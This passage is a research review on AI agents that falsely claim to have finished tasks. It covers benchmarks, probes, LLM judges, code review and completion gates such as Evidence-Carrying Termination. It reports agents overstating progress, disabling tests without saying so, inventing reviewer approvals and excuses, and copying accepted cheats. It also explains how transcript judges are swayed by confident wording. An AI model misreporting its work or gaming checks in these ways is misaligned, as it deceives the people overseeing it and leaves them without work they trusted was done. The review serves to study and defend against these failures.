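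GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled at least 87% of messages correctly before they acted and after the task was complete, but only 6–12% in between. The five models that did worst mid-task usually understated their progress when they were wrong. Of their wrong mid-task labels, 82–90% named an earlier stage and only 10–18% claimed completion too soon.

Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, named the correct stage 74–100% of the time in mid-task but only 48–64% once the task was complete. All their mistakes after completion named an earlier stage. They may have been waiting for the customer to confirm the fix, or they may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved, although some tasks correctly end with the problem unsolved and the customer transferred to a human. GPT-6 Astra was cautious here but made false claims in RUIBench, so a model that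 reports cautiously in one setting may not do so in another.

Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, from 12 scripted scenarios that let them control exactly when a report was due. In mid-task, the models often gave no report or called another tool instead. They gave wrong labels much less often. Telling the models the correct stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap for the six models with a clear mid-task drop, which suggests that they had not simply lost track of the stage.

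Withdrawing a tool the agent needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system had a much larger effect. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as incomplete as before. The agents may have meant that their own part was finished. The researchers made both changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered, but the result suggests that instructions should specify whether "done" refers to the agent's share or the whole task.

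### Short runs, unused budgets and relayed claims

Training on short tasks may make an agent stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short interactions quit early even when they could have continued, and in which agents left some of their allowed tool calls unused. Greenblatt suggests a related cause, that running out of context (the amount of text a model can process at once) may have meant failing the task in training. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out. But Opus 4.6 often stopped at 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (units of text) out of a million, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

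*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products within a fixed budget. In 21 of 60 runs, the budget ran out before the agent had submitted its work. When the researchers let agents continue past the limit, some improved substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early in the run, a problem that a larger budget can't fix. Greenblatt even found that agents used a stated budget as an excuse to stop.

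False claims can also come from other agents. A main agent that delegates a file review may receive only a summary from each subagent, so if it passes on a false one, it may be making an honest mistake. Smyth and colleagues found that about half of the reviews that remained incomplete after compulsory delegation still claimed full coverage. Greenblatt describes a model that merged several attempts at a task without mentioning that one had cheated. When Greenblatt asked, the model immediately identified the cheating, so it had the information but had not reported it.

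### Whether the agent knows

Here, an agent counts as knowing that its claim is false if it has registered that the work is unfinished and still claims completion. The robot experiments show that having the evidence in its record is not enough.

The simplest test is to ask the agent. Greenblatt found that agents asked whether they had followed all the instructions typically said at once that they had not. They could therefore recognise the omission, but the question may have prompted them to check for the first time. Greenblatt also asked Opus 4.5 why it had cited time constraints that did not exist, and the model said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this answer little weight, because a model may have no better access to its own motives than another model reading the same record.

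Before they finish a task, agents can often give a useful forecast of whether they will succeed. *BAGEN* (2026) ended each run as soon as the agent judged the task infeasible. This cut the tokens spent on failed runs by 28–64%, but also lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Some agents, however, recognised failure late or gave optimistic forecasts throughout.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang et al., 2026) used probes to predict early in a run that an agent would fail. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) trained probes to predict false completion reports by three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. Given one run with a false report and one without, the probe gave the run with the false report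 a higher risk score 91–93% of the time. The scores for runs with false reports were already higher while the agent was working, before it wrote the report.

These results are weaker evidence of knowledge than they look. In the *MCAIR* data, every false report came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, for example by removing a file, while many of the accurate reports came from tasks that worked normally. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting that the task was impossible. A better test would use only impossible tasks and measure whether the probe can separate agents that will admit failure from those that won't. Xu and colleagues decline to infer intent from their results.

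In their experiment with instructions, Qwen3-8B gave false reports in 73.6% of runs under a neutral prompt and 33.1% when the prompt asked it to report failures and limitations. For Gemma3-12B, the rate fell from 57.9% to 37.7%. The second prompt gave the models no new facts about the task, so many of the false reports can't be due to an inability to detect failure. But it may have made the models check more carefully as well as report more candidly.

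The clearest cases are those in which the agent's own record contradicts its claim. Transluce found agents that falsely said a reviewing agent had approved their work, and others that reasoned that they should not disable tests, then disabled them without saying so. Before agents could stop, Greenblatt required them to write a sentence confirming that they had completed a checklist, and they sometimes wrote it when it was plainly untrue. But agents can write even a plainly false sentence out of habit. Chen and colleagues found agents in simulated houses that reported success after making no progress at all. They concluded that the agents might have misjudged the situation or might report success as a default way to exit, but the agents' behaviour alone could not show which.

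A stronger experiment would keep the evidence fixed and change only what the agent believes about the grader. If the agent claimed success to a careless grader but admitted failure to a careful one, and answered a neutral question accurately in both cases, the false claim would be hard to explain as a mistake.

### Lying, laziness and error

If agents lie, giving them more time, giving them better evidence or asking them to confirm their claims will not make their reports true. Developers would have to change what training rewards, and overseers would need evidence that the agent can't invent. After o3, OpenAI tried to change the rewards by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The study did not test o3, so the training may have helped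 without solving the problem.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that Claude Code once said it had gone through 80 files after opening only 11. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to save computing power, which can conflict with users' instructions. After a user audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

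If agents stop early to save effort, then removing pressure to be brief, splitting up tasks or making the agent continue should help. Fu reports large improvements from a crude loop that forces agents to keep going. Greenblatt also got better results from smaller tasks and compulsory checklists, although a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 spend time on unproductive steps. But laziness explains only why an agent stops, not why it says it is done. An agent that does less work could still accurately report that it had opened 11 files.

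If false claims are honest errors, agents should also sometimes report finished work as unfinished. The newer models in the stage-report experiments did so, but Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work. Errors should also become rarer when an agent re-examines its evidence. Xu and colleagues tested this by having agents audit their own work whenever the probe's risk score was high. In Gemma3-12B, the rate of false reports was 17.2% with audits both during the work and before the final report, 30.7% with only the final audit, and 35.7% with only the audits during the work. But the audit prompts also told agents to disclose failures and substitutions, so the improvement may have come from greater honesty as well as from corrected mistakes.

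## Why overseers accept unfinished work

A false completion claim does the most harm when the overseer believes it. A model acting as judge, automatic tests and a human reviewer may all check the same work. These checks tend to miss different things, and a second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed.

### Models that judge from the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did the job. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 runs from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, divided roughly evenly among false claims, real successes and honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level under five prompts. The first simply asked whether the agent had completed the task. The second hid the agent's closing message,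 and the third hid everything the agent had written. The fourth told the judge to check five criteria first, and the fifth told it to go through the run turn by turn.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are, which makes it convenient for comparing judges, but an overseer can't learn from it how many false claims will get through at a particular threshold.

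The best of the 25 combinations, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64, and five did worse than guessing. Lack of information about the task was not the main problem, because Sonnet's AUROC was 0.63 even when Advani gave it the benchmark's specification, including the expected actions.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with phrases such as "successfully" than to runs that admitted failure. When Advani compared false claims of success directly with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that considered only the outcome would have had an AUROC of about 0.5. The lower values mean that these judges usually gave false claims lower failure scores than honest failures.

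In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, three judges saw only the list of calls to the apps. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concludes that the judges mistook long, complex series of calls for completed work. But all 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure, so a judge that correctly rejected every run could also have scored about 0.5. Sonnet's results are stronger evidence because it rated the false claims as more complete than the admitted failures. Its AUROC was 0.37 when it saw only the calls and 0.27 when it also saw the task and a reminder that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change.

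Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to rare ones. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld using only the sequence of calls, but it too was separating false claims from honest failures, which an overseer can already do by reading the status field. The tau2-bench result therefore matters more.

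Even a score of 0.83 requires labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used. Classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest classifier back to between 0.79 and 0.83.

Advani reports that with 10% of runs flagged for human review, a classifier caught 72% of false claims and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the published precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of its test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of false claims by flagging 10% of runs. The classifier still has the better AUROC, but half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a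 person should examine.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues had much more success using a model as the judge. Their FaithDetector, built on GPT-6 Astra, receives an agent's complete report and the full record of the work that preceded it. It splits the report into checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the evidence. The researchers' categories of unfaithful claims guide what it looks for.

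The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real work reports. In the baseline, the same model received the same material and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% | 93.06% |
| Same model, one open question | 60% | 79% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one number that is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. In one report, the agent said a list had infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

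The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the judges had different tasks. FaithDetector compares claims with the record, and it is given both. Advani's judges had to decide whether a database had ended in the right state, which a transcript may not show.

Advani's judges were also older models. GPT-6 Astra did fairly well even with the open question, and in the robot experiments a fresh copy rejected most false claims using the last camera images. Testing GPT-6 Astra on Advani's 295 runs, with both the simple prompts and the claim-by-claim method, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the method. Yang and colleagues also warn that their own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate the detector's score.

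### Tests that pass wrong work

Confident language doesn't affect automatic tests, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a startup test against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user immediately tried it.

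METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far test results differ from expert reviewers' judgments. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a program, which a maintainer merges into the main code or sends back. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions by running tests. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written each solution.

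METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. They would also have merged only 68% of the human solutions, all of which their projects had already accepted, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. The merge rate for the agents' passing solutions was about 45% lower than the rate for the human solutions.

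Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Passing the working ones is a false acceptance if the task was to write a change the project would merge, but not if it was only to fix the bug. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

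Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real pull requests may be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. In a small sample from METR's study, this happened in only 1 of 27 problems. A test that rejects correct work gives agents a reason to look for a way around it.

A series of successful tool calls is weaker evidence of a finished task than a passing test suite. In *EmailBench* (2026), which gives agents office tasks involving email, 99.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls ran without an observed error. But a call that runs without error can still use the wrong filter or do something the user never wanted.

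Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks built to catch unfinished work. ThinkingBox compares the final records with those the task required, regardless of the steps the agent took. Across twelve models, 12.1% of failed runs contained a successful tool call that made the wrong change, for instance to the wrong customer's record. In another 2.5%, the agent never attempted the necessary change. In most of the rest, the agent hit an error or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover.

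*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with newer models. Calls that succeeded but made the wrong change accounted for 28% of o3-pro's failures, compared with only about 2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nearly all the newer models' failures involved tool errors, failed preconditions or lookups that found nothing. A check that reads tool responses and ignores the closing message may therefore work better on the strongest models, although successful runs can contain errors too.

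### People who approve changes

Human reviewers can notice problems that tests miss, but only if they look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

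| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment, so silent approvals made up almost all of the extra work. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a good change may need no comment.

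He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. These coarse measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet, and reviewers who look less closely may notice fewer faults.

Evidence on whether people review AI-written work less is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those written with AI. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may largely reflect who uses AI most. For people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these developers already worked with less review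 than others.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the opposite trend. The share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. A project that is new to agents may merge their work freely at first and add rules later, whereas He and colleagues' company began by reviewing nearly everything and then ran short of reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

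Reviewers also decide quickly. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them. Half of the decisions on pull requests by OpenAI's Codex came within an hour, and projects merged 83% of its pull requests. For GitHub's Copilot, the median decision time was 13 hours and the merge rate was 43%. Fast decisions could result from careless approval or from small, easy changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. On average, agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, but pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones.

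These are elapsed times, which are a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. A pull request can wait unread for most of a day. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, also notes that the time before approval can include work on the change itself.

People who have seen a failure may look harder for it. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, respondents who had already met a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. The survey recorded impressions and didn't test whether anyone could spot a failure. A run of good results could instead lead a reviewer to relax, which would be unwise with current agents. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 91% of tasks, but succeeded all 20 times on only 25%.

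### How the errors combine

The amount of unfinished work that gets through depends on how many claims are false to begin with, how much unfinished work the tests pass, and how closely reviewers look at the rest. Let *b* be the share of completion claims that are false and *t* the share of unfinished work that passes the tests. Let *a* be the share of passing work that a reviewer examines closely, *d* the chance that a close examination catches unfinished work, and *g* the share of finished work that the checks accept. By Bayes' rule,

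unfinished share of accepted work = *bt*(1 − *ad*) / [*bt*(1 − *ad*) + (1 − *b*)*g*].

Suppose agents make 1,000 completion claims, of which 200 are false. Half of the unfinished work and 95% of the finished work passes the tests, leaving 100 unfinished items and 760 finished ones. Reviewers examine 39% of these closely, catch three-quarters of the unfinished items they examine, and never send back finished work. They catch about 29 of the 100 unfinished items, so overseers accept the other 71, which make up 8.5% of the 831 items accepted.

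The 39% is the share of pull requests at He and colleagues' company that received written comments before the surge, a rough stand-in for close attention. The other rows use the later figure of 21%. The remaining numbers are invented.

| Change | Unfinished items accepted | Share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 71 | 8.5% |
| Close review falls to 21% | 84 | 10.0% |
| Close review at 21%, tests pass only a quarter of unfinished work | 42 | 5.3% |
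| Close review at 21%, 400 of 1,000 claims false | 169 | 22.8% |

Losing nearly half of the close reviews raises the share only slightly, because most work didn't get a close review even before the surge. Better tests more than offset that loss. Harder tasks raise the share far more, because they lead to more false claims. If the number of claims also grew 3.1-fold, as pull requests did at that company, overseers would accept about 261 unfinished items instead of 71, even though the share had risen by only 1.5 percentage points.

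In the calculation, *d* must describe unfinished work that has already passed the tests. Such work is probably harder to recognise than unfinished work in general, and a reviewer who sees that every test passed may look less closely. If the two checks' error rates are measured separately, multiplying them would then make the combination look safer than it is.

### When other agents see what was accepted

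A false acceptance can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code and whether the checking system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6-luna, but several others also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

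In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated without an example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals permission and supplies a working method. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. That so many agents still copied supports the second, since the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. A reviewing model that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Rejecting bad work was therefore not enough to prevent copying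 while other agents could still read it.

Cheating partly carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem that came with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem in those networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

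These experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work. The results do suggest that the timing of a correction matters. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of them cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

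## Completion gates that require evidence for each claim

Developers can let an agent propose that a task is finished but have a second program, called a *completion gate*, decide whether to end the run or send the agent back to work. Some agent programs still have no such gate. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites DeepSeek's open-source harness, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

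Liu proposes a strict gate called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent must support every required item in its answer with a recorded tool result. A program that contains no language model then checks the support.

### Contract, ledger and certificate

ECT uses three records. The *contract* lists the items the answer must contain, the subject and dates each item must cover, and the calculations that may produce it. The agent can't write or change the contract during a run. The *ledger* holds a receipt for each tool call, which identifies the request and the response and shows whether the call succeeded and what subject and period it covered. To claim that it has finished, the agent submits a *certificate*, which gives a value for each item, cites the receipts behind that value and names the calculation that produced it.

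The certificate also contains a digest of the task description and another of the ledger. A digest is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The agent therefore can't reuse a certificate from another task or an earlier state of the ledger.

The verifier then checks, in order, that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and to the current ledger;
2. it contains every required item and no forbidden extras;
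3. every receipt it cites exists and comes from a successful call;
4. those receipts cover the right subject and period;
5. the contract allows the named calculation;
6. repeating the calculation gives the claimed value, within any tolerance the contract sets.

If every check passes, the run ends. If a check fails or the verifier crashes, the agent receives a reason code and continues working. Calculations are limited to a fixed list that includes sums, differences, ratios and rankings, so the agent can't supply its own code.

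### One task, two certificates

Suppose an agent must report a shop's refunds for March and April at its Boston branch, and the change between them. The contract lists three items. The agent looks up March and gets refunds of $80, $45 and $120 (receipt 1), then looks up April and gets $60 and $110 (receipt 2). It submits this certificate:

| Required item | Claimed value | Receipts | Calculation |
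|---|---|---|---|
| March refunds | $245 | 1 | Sum |
| April refunds | $170 | 2 | Sum |
| Change | −$75 | 1 and 2 | April sum minus March sum |

Both receipts exist, come from successful calls and cover Boston in the right months. The verifier repeats the three calculations, gets the same values and ends the run.

Now suppose the agent looks up only March, writes "Refunds came to $245 in March and fell in April", and submits a certificate with one item. The verifier finds two items missing and sends the agent back. The agent then looks up April. This adds a receipt, which changes the ledger's digest, so the agent has to submit a new certificate.

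If the agent had instead filled the gap with an invented receipt, it would have failed the third check. April figures from another branch would have failed the fourth, and a wrong total would have failed the sixth. The verifier never reads the closing message, so the confident wording that swayed Advani's judges can't affect its decision.

### Tests on faulty records and in live runs

Liu's first experiment used records of finished and unfinished work instead of running agents. It covered 36 invented data tasks, including lookups, totals and comparisons over time. Each task had one sound version and eight faulty ones, such as one with an item missing, a tool error hidden inside an apparently successful call, or a value altered after retrieval. The main comparison was with a stopping critic taken from an existing agent's code.

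ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty versions, while the critic accepted 252. Both accepted all 36 sound ones. For every task, the critic accepted seven faulty versions and declared the agent stuck in the eighth. It made these decisions using built-in shortcuts without calling a model, so the 252 acceptances show how permissive the shortcuts are but provide little evidence of how well a model can judge.

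Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full record, was a stronger comparison. It accepted 56 of the 288 faulty versions but refused 18 of the 36 sound ones. Another rule, which checked answers against the correct ones but ignored the evidence for them, accepted 144 of the faulty versions. This suggests that about half of the faulty versions had the right answer and were defective only in their support. Accepting one of these fails ECT's standard, but it would not be a false acceptance if the task required only the right answer.

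In the second experiment, agents worked on new tasks and could respond to the gate. Each run began from a record that was either ready for completion or missing something the agent could still obtain. Liu's main analysis covers 22 tasks with three runs from each starting point.

| Gate | Premature endings (66 unfinished starts) | Refusals of sound work (66 finished starts) | Supported completions (132 runs) | Mean turns |
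|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its original controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The controller in the second row also tries to recover when the agent is stuck. Liu had decided in advance that ECT's completion rate must not be more than 10 percentage points below this controller's. ECT's rate was 3.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.1.

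The totals imply that, of the 66 runs that began unfinished, 26 ended in supported completion with the controller and 40 ended prematurely; with ECT, 31 ended in supported completion and 35 ran out of turns or tool calls. ECT therefore helped a few more agents finish, but its main effect was that agents ran out of turns or tool calls instead of falsely claiming completion. On average, ECT used 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

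The faults in the first experiment closely matched the checks, which favours ECT. When Liu removed the check for missing items, all 36 versions with a missing item got through. Removing the repeated calculation let through all 36 altered values. The second experiment included three kinds of fault that were not in the first. Of the 18 unfinished runs with these faults, ECT ended none prematurely and the controller ended 6. The test is small, and Liu treats it as descriptive.

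### Simpler gates in everyday use

Claude Code users can add a *Stop hook*, a check that runs whenever the agent finishes responding and can make it continue. The hook can be a script that runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic, the script blocks the agent from stopping if it ends with exit code 2, but most other error codes let the agent stop by default. Many test programs signal failure with code 1, so a hook that only ran the tests could let the agent stop after they failed. To prevent this, the user has to convert the tests' failure code to 2 or set the hook to block on any failure. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar gap on GitHub, where a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied.

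Claude Code also overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without the agent making a tool call. This prevents an endless loop, but the run then ends even though the check never passed.

Other hooks use a model to decide. One kind calls a model once, while an experimental kind starts a second agent that can read files and run commands before it decides. Claude Code's goal check is the first kind, and Anthropic lists its possible verdicts as met, not yet met and impossible. The "impossible" verdict lets the agent stop without claiming success. OpenAI offers a similar command in Codex and suggests that users name a "verifiable end state". In Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge receives only the agent's last response, so the false message about the $80 refund could well pass.

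Sending an agent back to work without telling it what is wrong can be expensive. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. Designs that rejected the agent's claim and told it to keep working raised average success by 2 to 6 percentage points and cost 48–76% more than no added check. A separate model that tested the work and reported defects raised success by 4 to 10 points for at most 25% more. Rechecking can also damage finished work. In one deployment task, Kimi-K2.7-Code failed because it pushed test content to the live branches during a recheck and left it there. The run without a recheck passed. The study measured success, so it can't show how many false completion claims each design let through.

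### Other systems that audit completion

Liu cites several earlier systems with the same separation of roles. In Deng (2026), *Goal-Autopilot*, a model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. The run can end as done only if every check along the way has passed. Deng proves that this rule prevents false completion claims if three conditions hold: no check passes when its condition is false, the run can't reach "done" without going through the checks, and the checks together cover the whole goal.

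Of 1,050 Goal-Autopilot runs, 0.95% ended in a false completion claim, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar design that doesn't enforce the checks. But Goal-Autopilot succeeded in only about 8% of runs, compared with 28% for StateFlow. About 11% of Goal-Autopilot's completion claims were false, compared with 47% of StateFlow's. On real software repairs, Goal-Autopilot solved nothing in 750 runs, and all five of its completion claims were false. Most of the runs that stopped without a claim had never started, because an audit rejected the plan. In a pilot, that audit blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced correct work.

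*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor that can inspect the result but not change it. The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reports. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the success rate on the WeaveBench benchmark rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, though that gain also reflects smaller subtasks and a fresh context for each one. The auditor normally uses the same model as the executor, so the two may make the same mistakes.

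Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, use a graph to track the outstanding work of a team of agents and accept the result only when every required part has valid evidence. Dropping a part as irrelevant also requires evidence, so a team can't finish by leaving out the hard parts.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts users' corrections, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing, into checks for later tasks. Agents followed 54.0% of applicable preferences when they received the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when the same rules came with explicit criteria and a checker. If the evidence is insufficient, the checker returns "unknown" and does not count the rule as followed.

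Two more recent systems address outdated or irrelevant evidence. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in a commercial design product that accepts evidence only for the exact version of the code that was tested. It also checks that the new version is running instead of trusting an accepted deployment request. Such a gate should catch the "deployed and healthy" report that rested on a health check of the old version. Only five changes reached the test-release stage (three went ahead and two stopped), too few to estimate an error rate. For on-screen work, *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses a separate visual verifier to check new screenshots for evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent can't take credit for something that was already true.

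### What a gate takes on trust

A gate can enforce only the requirements it contains. If the shop in the example doesn't count cancelled refunds but the contract omits that rule, ECT could certify $245 even though it includes a cancelled refund. In Deng's early tests, one weak model turned a request for a file called hello.py into a check for hellopy.py. The agent passed that check and reported success.

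Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates that a missing result could satisfy, all in code that had passed review and shipped. One gate accepted a set of accounts if debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because empty accounts balance. The prompt forbade deletion, but the gate didn't check for it.

Somebody also has to write the requirements for each task. That is reasonable for a report that a company produces every week, but for a one-off request it can take longer than the work itself. *Veritas* (2026) has agents write the verifier, with instructions to accept any correct solution and reject work that only looks complete. This saves labour, but if the agent misunderstands the task, the gate will check for the wrong things.

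ECT also assumes that the program writing the ledger is honest and accurate. A digest reveals whether a receipt was changed later, but not whether it was false from the start. The gate in *Agentic process evidence* verifies signatures and log digests outside the agent, which makes forgery harder. A properly signed record can still be wrong.

Some goals can't be written as conditions that a program can check. A contract can require that an apology to a customer mention the refund and stay under 200 words, but a program can't determine whether the apology is tactful. Liu's tasks avoid this problem because they use invented data and every answer follows from a short list of calculations. The results therefore don't show how much ordinary agent work ECT could cover.

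### Failures that a fixed rule can and can't remove

| Failure | What a fixed rule can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A required item is missing | Every listed item is present | Whether the list is complete |
| The evidence concerns the wrong subject or version | The recorded subject, dates and version match | Whether the record is accurate |
| A figure doesn't follow from the data | The calculation gives that figure | Whether it was the right calculation |
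| The agent never opened some files | The record shows that it opened each one | Whether it noticed the defects in them |
| A program contains a fault | The tests ran on this version and passed | Whether the tests miss the fault |
| An explanation is unclear | Little beyond length and required content | Whether a reader would understand it |

A gate that required a record of every file opened could have prevented the false claims of a full review in OverclaimBench. It would not have ensured that agents found every defect, since agents that opened every file still missed 32% of the defects.

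A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, but as *VReAct* (2026) notes, it passes any error it doesn't describe. Its false acceptance rate therefore depends on which errors occur. After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false acceptances among 209 deliberately broken results. When they left the gates unchanged and introduced new kinds of defect, the rate was 23.3%. ECT's result of 0 out of 288 is open to the same doubt, because Liu designed the faults around the checks.

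For the uncertain parts, an overseer needs a second check, such as a model or a person, that may itself be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a model's approval as well as a fixed gate's can't increase false acceptances, although it can increase refusals of sound work. As with tests and reviewers, the overseer must measure the second check's error rate on claims that have already passed the first.

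Suppose 200 completion claims are false and a gate catches 120 of them. A model judge would wrongly accept 5% of those 120 and 30% of the other 80. Its error rate across all 200 is 15%, which would predict 12 false acceptances among the 80 claims that reach it, but it would actually accept 24. If the agent can revise and resubmit after a refusal, the total could be higher, because each attempt is another chance for unfinished work to pass.

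## Statistical rules for stopping a study early

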